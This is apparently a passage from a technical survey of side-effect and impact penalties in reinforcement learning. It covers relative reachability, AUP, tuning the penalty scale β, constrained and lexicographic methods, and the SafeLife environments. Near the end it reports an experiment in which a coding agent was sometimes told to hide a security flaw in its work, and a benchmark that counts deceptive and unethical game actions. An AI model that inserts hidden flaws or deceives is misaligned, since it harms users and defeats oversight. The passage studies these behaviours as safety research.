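Adding the bonus creates the same incentives as subtracting relative reachability with an inaction baseline. For one goal state, relative reachability measures the loss max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ), which equals γⁿ′ minus the value of the future task. The agent cannot affect γⁿ′ at a given time step, because it depends only on what happens by default. Naiff and Goel therefore treat future tasks as a variant of relative reachability, equivalent to it when nothing happens by chance.

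The experiments compared this bonus with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. One environment had a vase on the shortest path to the goal, and another was the box environment. In two puzzles based on the game Sokoban, the agent had to collect coins and could save time by pushing boxes into positions from which nobody could retrieve them. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task is irreversible. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

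| Extra reward | Vase on the path | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start protected the vase, because the agent could reach the goal without doing anything irreversible. In the coin puzzles, the agent lost this reward as soon as it picked up a coin, and then treated the boxes as carelessly as an agent without the reward. The exact future-task method avoided every side effect where it could run. The small neural network that replaced it used less memory, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle.

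### When size and harm come apart

All of these quantities measure how much has changed for the agent, but a small change can do far more harm than a large one. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system earns reward for production and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases relative to an idle plant.

Suppose two reactions each make products worth 50 points. One releases 100 kg of oxygen and the other releases 10 kg of a poison. At β = 0.1 per kilogram, the oxygen reaction returns 40 points and the poisonous one returns 49. At β = 1, the returns are −50 and 40. At β = 10, both returns are negative and the plant shuts down. No positive β makes the system choose the oxygen reaction, because the penalty depends on the mass of the waste but not its toxicity.

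The penalty can also discourage good side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that discovers how to remove carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work. People would want it to do so, but the penalty would push it not to. Lindner and colleagues concede that side effects this good may be rare.

Mass is a cruder measure than reachability or attainable utility, but those have a related weakness. The measured deviation can stay low while the real impact on the world is large. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. If the plant's controller can only open and close valves, poisoning a river may not change anything the controller could do later.

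The value-difference form lets a designer respond by giving more weight to the states or goals that people care about. Krakovna and colleagues propose adding a weight for each state to relative reachability and learning the weights from human feedback. They make a similar suggestion for the probabilities of future tasks. A function that assigns a high value to clean water would distinguish the poison from the oxygen, and one that assigns a high value to less carbon dioxide in the air could reward removing it, provided f gives credit for gains.

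Turner and colleagues describe how an agent might acquire auxiliary Q-functions through training. It would first learn to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with the factory's equipment. When given a more ambitious task, it would keep the Q-functions from the earlier ones and be penalized for breaking vases, making messes or damaging equipment. The designers would not have to list these accidents individually, but they would still have to choose the training tasks.

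Lindner and colleagues accept that weighted value functions can distinguish good effects from bad ones, but they point out that someone must then specify values that are accurate enough across all states. This is the same problem that led designers to use a general penalty, and they can make the same mistakes when specifying these values. Equal weights give at least some protection to every state the agent can affect, whereas a state with a weight of zero has none. If the designer of the chemical plant leaves the river out of every auxiliary function, the system can poison the river without a penalty.

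## How the scale trades task completion against side effects

Once a designer has chosen a baseline and a deviation measure, β is the only part of the formula left to set. Its effect is easiest to follow if two numbers describe each policy π. T(π) is the expected task return and D(π) is the expected total deviation, both summed over a run with the usual discounting. The agent looks for the policy with the largest value of

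```
T(π) − β · D(π)
```

Neither number depends on β, so changing β only changes which policy scores highest.

### Raising β never raises the measured deviation

Take two scales, β₁ < β₂. Let π₁ be the best policy at β₁, with task return T₁ and total deviation D₁, and let π₂ be the best policy at β₂, with T₂ and D₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own scale:

```
T₁ − β₁·D₁ ≥ T₂ − β₁·D₂
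T₂ − β₂·D₂ ≥ T₁ − β₂·D₁
```

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves

```
(β₂ − β₁) · (D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0
```

The first bracket is positive, so D₁ ≥ D₂. The first inequality then gives T₁ − T₂ ≥ β₁·(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0. Raising β therefore never increases the best policy's total deviation or its task return.

The proof applies to perfectly trained agents and to the deviation that the formula measures, which may differ from harm. In Sushi, for example, the penalty with the starting-state baseline led the agent to take the diner's dish away, because doing so lowered the measured deviation.

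### The range of β that produces careful work

Suppose a cook earns R for an omelette. Breaking the eggs has a total deviation of d_need. A vase stands on the direct way to the stove, and knocking it over adds d_extra. Walking around the vase costs c points of task return. The cook has three options:

| Policy | Task return | Total deviation | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
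| Work carefully | R − c | d_need | R − c − β·d_need |
| Work carelessly | R | d_need + d_extra | R − β·(d_need + d_extra) |

Careful work beats careless work if β·d_extra is more than c, and it beats doing nothing if β·d_need is less than R − c. Both hold only when

```
c / d_extra  <  β  <  (R − c) / d_need
```

Suppose c is 2 and both deviations are 0.5. If the omelette is worth 50, β has to lie between 4 and 96. If the omelette is worth 3, β would have to be above 4 and below 2, so no value works.

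| β | R = 50: careful | R = 50: careless | Best | R = 3: careful | R = 3: careless | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 49 | careless | 0.5 | 2 | careless |
| 2.9 | 46.55 | 47.1 | careless | −0.45 | 0.1 | careless |
| 3.1 | 46.45 | 46.9 | careless | −0.55 | −0.1 | nothing |
| 10 | 43 | 40 | careful | −4 | −7 | nothing |
| 100 | −2 | −50 | nothing | −49 | −97 | nothing |

With R = 3, the cook does nothing while β is above 3 and switches directly to careless work once β falls below 3.

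The range exists only if R is greater than c·(1 + d_need/d_extra), which is 4 in this example. The two deviations affect this condition only through their ratio, so multiplying every deviation by the same factor moves both ends of the range but cannot create a range where none exists. The ratio depends on the deviation measure. Under relative reachability, breaking a second object adds less deviation than breaking the first. If breaking the eggs adds 0.5, also breaking the vase adds only 0.25, which raises the lower end of the range from 4 to 8.

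On the original vase board, d_need was 0 because walking to the goal changed nothing that mattered, so any β above 4 worked. A designer could try to get the same result for other tasks by leaving the intended effects out of the measure. For an AI whose job is to send a message, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the message's content from the impact measure, but they warn that the message itself can then be dangerous.

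A general penalty also has to suit more than one task. Suppose the same cook gets a second job worth 5 points, with the same c and the same deviations. The cook does this job carefully only when β is between 4 and 6, so at β = 10 the cook makes the omelette carefully but refuses the second job.

### A careful policy that no β selects

A plot of the three policies for R = 3 shows why the range is empty:

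```
task return
 3 |                            careless
   |
 2 |
   |              x  (coin flip)
 1 |              careful
   |
 0 | nothing
   +---------------------------------------
     0            0.5           1     total deviation
```

The point x lies halfway along the straight line from "nothing" to "careless". A cook who flips a coin to choose between those two policies has an expected deviation of 0.5, the same as the careful cook, but an expected task return of 1.5 instead of 1. The coin flip scores half a point more than careful work at every β. That score is the average of the scores for doing nothing and for working carelessly, so at least one of those two policies scores higher than careful work.

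For R = 50, the careful policy has a task return of 48 at a deviation of 0.5, where the line between two other policies reaches only 25. A policy can be the only one that maximizes a weighted sum only if it lies above every such line.

### Why the task reward needs an upper limit

Raising R from 3 to 50 opened a workable range, but a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for damage. Suppose the cook gets a reward of 50 for every omelette, with no cap, and could make 1,000 more by taking over the neighbours' kitchens. If this adds 100 to the total deviation, the penalty at β = 10 is 1,000, while the extra reward is 50,000. A β just above 500 would stop the plan, but it would also stop the cook from making the first omelette, and it would still allow a plan to make ten times as many omelettes in the same kitchens.

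The upper bound that Armstrong and Levinstein put on the task's value limits how much deviation the reward can pay for. If doing nothing has no return and no deviation, the best policy must have a penalised return of at least zero. With a task return of at most T_max, this gives

```
D(π) ≤ T_max / β
```

So with a limit of 50 and β = 10, the total deviation of the best policy is at most 5. This bound also covers damage the designer never thought of, provided it adds to the measured deviation. But the bound is loose. Careless work in the example has a total deviation of 1, which the bound rules out only if β is above 50, even though any β above 4 is enough to prevent careless work when R is 50.

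Under such a bound, the AI reaches a point where more work would add more penalty than reward. Suppose n paperclips are worth 50·(1 − 1/2ⁿ) points and each one adds a penalty of 0.1. The eighth paperclip adds about 0.2 points and the ninth slightly less than 0.1, so the AI stops at eight. If every paperclip were worth 1 point, it would never stop. The bound also limits how much the AI can gain by making success more certain. An AI that is already 99% sure of its 50 points can gain at most 0.5 more, so it has no reason to take a precaution that adds a penalty of more than 0.5.

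### Capping the total deviation

A designer could instead set a limit b on the total deviation and let the agent maximise the task return within that limit. With b = 0.5 and R = 3, a cook who must choose one of the three policies works carefully, because careless work exceeds the limit and doing nothing earns less. No value of β would lead the cook to choose careful work.

If the cap applies to the *expected* deviation and the cook may randomise, the best choice is the coin flip. It stays within the cap on average and earns 1.5 instead of 1, but in half the runs the cook breaks both the eggs and the vase. A cap that had to hold in every run would rule this out.

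Randomising can also be a problem when the omelette is worth 50. If the designer sets the cap at 0.6 to leave a margin, the cook works carefully in four out of five runs and carelessly in one out of five. This reaches the cap and raises the task return from 48 to 48.4.

### β as a Lagrange multiplier

A problem with such a cap is called a constrained Markov decision process. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the agent learns one value function for reward and a second one for the cost that the cap limits. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most safe reinforcement learning handles the cap with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the amount by which a policy exceeds it:

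```
L(π, β) = T(π) − β · (D(π) − b)
```

For a fixed β, the term β·b is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one the impact penalty would select. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe the scale as the multiplier of an implied constraint. A policy that is best at some positive β has the highest task return among policies with no more deviation than its own, since any policy that improved on it would have scored higher at that β. By choosing β = 10 for the omelette worth 50, the designer has in effect capped deviation at 0.5.

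The multiplier is the extra reward the agent could earn per additional unit of permitted deviation. With a cap of 0.6, the cook could earn 4 more points per additional unit, so the matching β is 4.

Finding the β that matches a given cap is harder. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that suitable weights depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. Programs therefore adjust the multiplier after each batch of experience. In the notation used here, the rule is

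```
β ← max( 0, β + η · (D − b) )
```

where D is now the deviation just observed and η is a step size. Suppose η is 0.2, β starts at zero, the cap is 0.5, and the cook finds the best policy for the current β before every run. With R = 50, the cook works carelessly for about 40 runs, each of which raises β by 0.1. Once β passes 4, the cook works carefully, the deviation equals the cap and β stops changing. With R = 3, β rises to 3 and then moves back and forth around it. The cook alternates between careless work and doing nothing, and never works carefully.

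This alternation matches the coin flip on average. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves the general result, assuming that at least one policy stays strictly below the cap. Each β gives a maximum of L over policies, and the smallest of these maxima equals the best task return that a randomising agent can get within the cap. For the cook with R = 3, both are 1.5. Without randomisation, the best return is 1, which leaves a gap of 0.5.

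Even the right β may not identify the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third. For almost all weights on the two requirements, the highest-scoring policy fails at least one of them. At the one remaining pair of weights, every policy scores the same, so maximizing the score doesn't favor policies that meet both requirements. Similarly, at β = 3, the cook scores the same for doing nothing, working carelessly or any mixture of the two.

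One solution is to train the agent for all values of the multiplier and keep updating the multiplier after training, while the agent acts. In a test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met the requirements in all 100 runs. The multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen short so far, and the agent switches policy when the shortfall becomes large. This suits a patrol, where the agent can make up for missed visits, but it is less suitable for side effects, because later inaction can't undo damage such as a broken vase.

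Many recent methods try to adjust the multiplier more steadily. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a technique from control engineering to reduce its oscillations. One method compared in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has no multiplier. It takes a step that improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step that reduces the cost otherwise. Other researchers set a limit for every state instead of one for the whole run, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* argues that a single number β cannot enforce such limits.

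### Putting the task first

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) limits the loss on the task instead of the deviation. The agent first works out the best possible task return. It then picks the policy with the smallest expected side-effect penalty among those that lose at most δ of this return, where δ is called the slack. In an example from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a user accepts a trip that takes up to 20% longer than the fastest one.

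Saisubramanian and colleagues argue against combining the task reward and the side effects in a weighted sum, because the two may have different units, such as minutes and the cost of cleaning a rug. They add that the weights need tuning and may not guarantee how well the agent will do its task.

With a slack of 2, a cook who has to choose one of the three policies works carefully whether the omelette is worth 50 or 3. In the second case T* is 3, so doing nothing loses too much, and careful work has less deviation than careless work. Randomising would again undermine this result:

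| Rule | R = 50 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with scale β | careful if β is between 4 and 96 | never careful |
| Cap of 0.5, no randomising | careful | careful |
| Cap of 0.5 on average, randomising | careful | careless in half of runs, otherwise nothing |
| Slack of 2, no randomising | careful | careful |
| Slack of 2 on average, randomising | careful | careless in a third of runs, otherwise nothing |

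Saisubramanian and colleagues find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, the second time with every action that causes a side effect disabled. The slack is the difference between the two returns, which is 46 − 44 = 2 on the vase board. If the task cannot be done without side effects, the procedure returns an infinite slack and the user has to pick a number. This would happen to the cook if broken eggs counted as a side effect, so the method requires information about which changes people mind. In their framework, the agent learns this from human feedback or by exploring, whereas a general impact penalty is meant to work without this information.

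The agent has to divide the slack δ among its decisions. One rule allows an action only if it loses at most (1 − γ)·δ compared with the best action in that state, which keeps the total loss within δ. With γ = 0.95, a slack of 2 allows a loss of 0.1 per decision, and a detour that loses 2 points at a single decision would need a slack of 40. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* mentions a claim from earlier work that an algorithm can ignore these bounds and still be useful in practice, though it loses the theoretical guarantee.

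Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their method with a version of the r − β·d penalty on two simulated tasks, pushing a box past a rug and driving past puddles near pedestrians. Both methods used side-effect penalties learned from feedback. The weighted sum did poorly regardless of the amount of feedback. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to an agent given full information about them in advance. Errors in the learned model therefore explain much of the difference. They also tried only values of β from 0.1 to 0.9, so a larger β might have done better. In a separate test, raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value tended to reduce side effects with little loss in task performance.

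A designer could reverse the order and put low impact first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward and then use a second to choose among the policies that are best for the first, and applies them to safety constraints. With a general impact measure and no slack, putting low impact first would make the cook do nothing, because only inaction has zero deviation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that a strict order suits only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

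Putting the task first can instead allow large side effects when the task requires them. If the only way to make the omelette has a total deviation of 20, a cook with β = 10 and R = 50 gives up the task, since the penalty of 200 exceeds the reward. A cook who puts the task first with a slack of 2 goes ahead, because doing nothing would lose all 50 points, which is more than the slack allows. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

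## How the scale is chosen and whether a safe value exists

For the omelette worth 50 points, any β between 4 and 96 produced careful work, but finding that range required the exact task return and deviation of every policy, which a designer rarely knows in advance. The three remaining ways to set β are reasoning about units, testing the agent at different values, and adjusting β in response to the harm the agent does.

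### Converting deviation into reward

The designer measures the task reward in points and the deviation in some other unit, such as a fraction of states lost or kilograms of waste. Lindner and colleagues point out that β therefore has to convert one unit into the other. Suppose the designer of the vase board had instead set the reward at +5 for the goal and −0.1 per move. Without a penalty, the routes would rank as before, but the β needed to protect the vase would fall from 4 to 0.4. Turner and colleagues prove for AUP that multiplying the task reward and β by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

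AUP removes the unit of the deviation by division. The penalty for action a in state s is

```
β · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |  /  Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)
```

The denominator is the total reward the agent could collect under the auxiliary functions if it did nothing on this step. In the earlier example with three functions, the values after standing still were 6, 7 and 3, and moving right changed them by 5 in total. The normalised deviation is 5/16, or about 0.31. At β = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses 0.21 points.

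Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten leaves the penalty unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, but adding a constant changes it. With γ = 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward raises each Q-value by 1/(1 − γ) = 250 in an endless run. The differences still add up to 5, but the denominator rises from 16 to 766, so the normalised deviation falls below 0.01. The penalty almost disappears, although the auxiliary functions rank all policies exactly as before. The designer can avoid this by dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action, which Turner and colleagues also suggest. That penalty is a sum of differences, so added constants cancel.

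The denominator also varies from state to state, so the same loss is penalized more when the agent could collect fewer points after standing still. Losing 4 points is a deviation of 0.25 if the agent could have collected 16, but 0.5 if it could have collected only 8.

Other researchers normalise each part of the state separately. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables of an environment and penalises changes to the rest. It divides the weight for each variable by that variable's range, so a variable that runs from 0 to 1,000 cannot dominate one that runs from 0 to 1. The overall weight still had to be chosen, and it was 10 for two of the learning algorithms and 2 for a third.

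### Why the agent never finishes when β is above 1

In four of Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal cell, which ends the episode. It can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so every Qᵢ for the final move is zero. The numerator then equals the denominator and the normalised deviation is 1. Reaching the goal is therefore worth

```
1 − β
```

At β = 0.67, the agent gains a net 0.33 points by finishing. When β is above 1, it loses points by finishing, so it never does. This limit is the same in all four gridworlds, even though the auxiliary rewards are random, so a designer using this normalisation knows the upper end of the range for β before training. If the goal were worth 50 points instead of 1, the limit would be 50.

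This limit comes from how the penalty treats the end of an episode, not from any harm the agent does. The penalty counts the end as the loss of everything the agent could still have collected, which removes two thirds of its reward at the default β. Reaching the goal has the same deviation as an accident that destroyed all the agent's options.

Turner and colleagues varied β for the version of AUP that learns without a model. In Options, where the agent can trap a crate in a corner, the side effect returned at small values of β. A rough calculation suggests that the largest workable value could be more than ten times the smallest. If the safe route takes two extra steps, the discounted value of the goal falls by about 0.8%. If trapping the crate has a normalised deviation of 0.1, and the penalties for ordinary moves are ignored, the safe route is better when 0.1·β is more than 0.008·(1 −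 β), so β must be above about 0.07.

### Tuning against a hidden score

Krakovna and colleagues chose β by grid search, trying each of the values 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. For each penalty in each environment, they kept the value with the highest average hidden performance over the last 100 training episodes.

Neighbouring values on this list differ by a factor of about three, so the search could miss a narrow range. For the omelette worth 50 points, it would find two good values, 10 and 30. For the cook's second job, worth 5 points, only values between 4 and 6 work, and the list has nothing between 3 and 10. A score of 0 could therefore mean either that no β works or that the search skipped one that does. However, the main failures, such as unreachability's failure in the box environment, have explanations that apply at every β.

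The larger problem is that this method needs the hidden score. A designer who could write such a score for a real workplace could use it as the reward and would not need a general penalty. Without the score, the designer sees only eight trained agents and their task rewards, and the agent with the highest task reward may be the one that left the box in the corner.

If a combination of baseline and deviation measure fails in a gridworld even at its best β, the problem is probably the combination rather than the tuning. Success shows that at least one value of β produces the desired behaviour in that gridworld. It doesn't show that a single value would work in Sushi, Vase and Box together, because Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each.

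Turner and colleagues provide some evidence that a single value of β can work across tasks, since their full AUP agent passed all five tests with β = 0.67. But the task reward was 1 in every test and the penalty was normalised, which made this easier than finding one value for tasks with different rewards.

Lindner and colleagues expect designers to tune the penalty in a sequence of test environments that become increasingly like the real one. For a system that trades financial assets, the designer might first replay historical data and then try extreme inputs. People can judge the results without writing a complete score in advance, but they can correct β only for side effects that appear in the tests.

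### Starting high and lowering β

A designer without a hidden score can start with a β so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent starts doing useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the most obvious option. It seems cautious because the early settings are too strict rather than too lax.

What the agent does first depends on a simple ratio. Doing nothing scores zero, and a policy π scores T(π) − β·D(π), so π beats doing nothing once

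```
β  <  T(π) / D(π)
```

As β falls, the first policy to pass this test is the one with the most task return per unit of deviation. For the omelette worth 50, careful work has a ratio of 48/0.5 = 96 and careless work has a ratio of 50, so careful work passes first. For the omelette worth 3, careful work has a ratio of 2 and careless work has a ratio of 3, so careless work passes first, however slowly the designer lowers β.

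The size of each reduction matters too. Lindner and colleagues warn that with a fixed step, the designer might always jump from a value that causes inaction to one that causes unsafe behaviour, and that other common tuning procedures have the same problem. The table shows what happens if the designer starts at β = 200 and stops as soon as the cook does anything.

| Job | Workable β | Subtract 50 each time | Halve each time | Reduce by 10% each time |
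|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette worth 50 | 4 to 96 | careful at 50 | careful at 50 | careful at 95.7 |
| Second job, worth 5 | 4 to 6 | careless at 0 | careless at 3.13 | careful at 5.56 |
| Omelette worth 3 | none | careless at 0 | careless at 1.56 | careless at 2.96 |

Proportional reductions are safer than fixed ones because they get smaller as β does. A 10% reduction can skip the range of safe values only if the range's upper end is less than about 1.11 times its lower end. But the designer doesn't know how narrow the range is, so no step is certain to be small enough.

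Armstrong and Levinstein raised this problem in 2015. They imagine a designer who adjusts the scale for a million steps while the AI does nothing, then passes over the safe range in a single step. Their main objection, however, is that there may be no safe range. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI has done something, and this could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If the AI can predict such consequences, every useful action has a large impact.

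The earlier condition for a workable range, R > c·(1 + d_need/d_extra), shows why this would be serious. Suppose being careful reduces the reward by 2 points, the news that the AI has acted adds 1,000 to the deviation of any useful plan, and carelessness adds 1. The task reward R would then have to exceed 2,002 for a workable range to exist. Chaotic environments cause the same difficulty.

Turner and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude from their results in Options that a designer can "seemingly" decrease β until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not conservative enough. In that gridworld, the safe route gives up almost no reward, and the agent can finish without trapping the crate. After a failure, the experimenters can also return the crate to its original place and train another agent.

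Their optimism is reasonable for tasks where careful work earns the most reward per unit of deviation, the penalty's scale is reduced in small enough steps, and the designer can test each setting where mistakes do no lasting damage. Armstrong and Levinstein are concerned with a very powerful AI acting in the world, where a single bad setting might do so much damage that nobody could try another. A good simulator would help, but only if it includes the consequences that matter.

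Lowering β is also unsafe if the deviation measure doesn't track harm. In the chemical-plant example, the poisonous reaction earns 5 points per kilogram of waste and the harmless one earns 0.5, so as β falls, the agent starts the poisonous reaction first.

### The scale as doubt about the reward

Turner and colleagues also suggest thinking of β, before any testing, as roughly how wrong the designer believes the task reward might be. A designer who trusted the reward completely would set β to zero, and one who suspected large omissions would set it high.

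Lindner and colleagues describe a similar view from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data and a posterior is what they believe afterwards. The penalty acts as the prior, and β controls how far the result can move from it. For side effects, the prior belief is that the world should stay close to the baseline, and the task reward is the reason to depart from it.

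A small calculation turns this into a number. Suppose the designer thinks there is a probability p that the reward omits something important, in which case each unit of deviation does h points of harm. The expected true return of a policy is then

```
T(π) − p·h·D(π)
```

This is the penalised return with β = p·h. If p is 10% and h is 100 points, β should be 10.

The calculation shows that doubt alone cannot determine β, because the designer also needs to estimate the harm in the same points as the task reward. If the designer rewrites the reward in units ten times smaller, β has to be ten times larger even though the doubt is unchanged. The formula also assumes that every unit of deviation is equally harmful, which is false for oxygen and poison. A designer who has overlooked a serious side effect may well be confident in the reward, and so choose a low β when a high one is needed.

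### Adjusting β from observed harm

The methods above fix β before the agent starts work, but a program can also adjust the weight as evidence comes in. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this during training, though it deals with agents that have to withstand disturbances and not with side effects. The designer sets a minimum for worst-case performance, and the program raises the weight while the policy is not robust enough and lowers it as robustness improves.

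*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight β of a penalty modelled on AUP while the agent is in use. At each step, a group of evaluators, which may be smaller language models, scores several candidate actions, including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's. The program chooses the action with the highest utility minus β times the penalty, so a new β takes effect immediately, without retraining.

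After the action, the program receives a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the scale:

```
β ← β + η · (ℓ − α)
```

Here α is the average loss the designer is willing to accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises β by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. The rule resembles the multiplier update for a cap on deviation, but it uses harm instead of measured deviation, so a person or program has to judge the harm after each action.

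The method is called conformal because it comes from conformal decision theory, which controls the average loss without assuming anything about how often different situations occur. The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After n actions,

```
average loss = α + (βₙ − β₀) / (η·n)
```

where β₀ is the starting value and βₙ the current one. The scale cannot rise forever. Let β_max be the largest gain in utility per unit of penalty that any action offers over the baseline action. Once β reaches β_max, the program always chooses the baseline action. Overman and Bayati assume that this action is harmless, so β then stops rising. If it starts no higher than β_max + η, it never goes above that value, which gives

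```
average loss ≤ α + ( (β_max − β₀)/η + 1 ) / n
```

For example, if β_max is 1, β₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and α is 0.05, the average loss is at most 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires a finite number of states and actions, and a positive penalty for every action other than the baseline.

Imperfect feedback weakens the bound. If the judgement of each action can arrive up to D steps late, the bound rises by D/n, which shrinks over time. Random errors that average to zero also matter less over time. But a judge that consistently underestimates harm can shift the long-run rate by up to the size of its error.

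Unlike the cautious dial-lowering procedure, starting at β₀ = 0 lets the agent act without a penalty at first and raises β only after harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati construct an example in which every action is harmful until β reaches β_max, which takes 11 actions with the numbers above. A designer with a good estimate of β_max could start there instead. In either case, the program lowers β after harmless actions and may keep doing so until harm occurs again.

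Overman and Bayati tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games with labels for 13 kinds of unethical behaviour, such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the actions by their value in the game, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were the evaluators. The loss counted ethical violations beyond the fewest possible in each situation. Each run started with β at zero and lasted 100 steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

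| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty (β = 0) | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess violations at the 5% target in *Hero of Kendrickstone* to the short runs. Stricter targets led to higher peak values of β, as intended. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much as the agent without a penalty, but in *Pendragon Rising* it earned about a fifth less.

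The test depends on information that a designer often lacks, because it needs a judge that can already recognise violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and the baseline action was whichever candidate had the lowest count. The program could therefore have avoided all excess violations by always choosing that action. Calibration let it accept a chosen rate of violations in return for more reward.

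The rule also stayed close to its targets in a coding test where an agent was sometimes told to hide a security flaw in its work. With a target of 5%, 5.0% of the chosen solutions contained such a flaw. The chosen solutions solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the baseline and 29.0% without a penalty. In another version, the rate of flawed solutions stayed between 3.8% and 6.7% while the share of tasks with these instructions jumped from 20% to 80% and later fell back.

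Overman and Bayati compared their rule with ordinary AUP in a gridworld they designed to show the benefit of adapting β. The agent harms animals by entering their cells. Animals are common in summer and rare in winter, so no fixed β suits the whole year. When both agents caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adaptive agent earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with a fixed β of 0.2.

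Over 70 steps in each season, the adaptive agent did less harm in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19). Its total harm was slightly greater, at 116 against 107. The rule controls how often the agent does harm, and this test counted a step as one violation no matter how many animals were in the cell.

Calibrating β cannot make up for a penalty that is too small for harmful actions. If a harmful action is worth 1 point more than the baseline action and its penalty before scaling is only 0.01, β has to reach 100 to prevent it. A β that high would probably also rule out most useful actions. Evaluators that score harmful actions very differently from the baseline action allow a lower β.

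Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. A target rate makes sense for small harms that recur often enough to learn from. A factory fire would count as a loss of at most 1, so with a step size of 0.1, β would rise by less than 0.1, and only after the fire.

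## Tests of penalties in larger environments

The earlier tests, with their conveyor belts, boxes and off-switches, take place on boards with a few dozen states. Krakovna and colleagues kept to such boards in 2020 because good and bad behaviour are harder to isolate in a more complex environment. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a much larger environment that year, but had to give up the exact calculations that small boards allow.

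### What stops the exact methods from scaling

Relative reachability's table of state pairs soon becomes too large to fill as the environment grows. The vase board has 19 states, and so 361 pairs. A board of 26 × 26 cells, each either alive or dead, has 2⁶⁷⁶ states, a number with 204 digits, so no program can list the states, let alone the pairs.

The inaction baselines need a simulator. In a gridworld, the program can run the environment's own code with a no-op action, but a robot in a kitchen has no such code to run.

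AUP doesn't need the simulator, but in a large environment it needs a separately trained neural network in place of the small table for each auxiliary reward. The random rewards used in the gridworlds make this training harder, because if every state has an unrelated random reward, a network can't infer the value of a new state from similar ones.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced environments for studying side effects on a larger scale. They are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead and all cells update together. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and others grow chaotically. Removing one cell can destroy a whole pattern several steps later.

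An agent walks around this grid and can create or remove a living cell next to it. SafeLife has three kinds of task:

- Creation ("append"): the agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a marked area.
- Removal ("prune"): it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes.
- Navigation: it only has to reach the exit.

Green patterns often stand next to the cells that matter for the task. They do not affect the reward, and many fall apart if the agent disturbs them. Some boards also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

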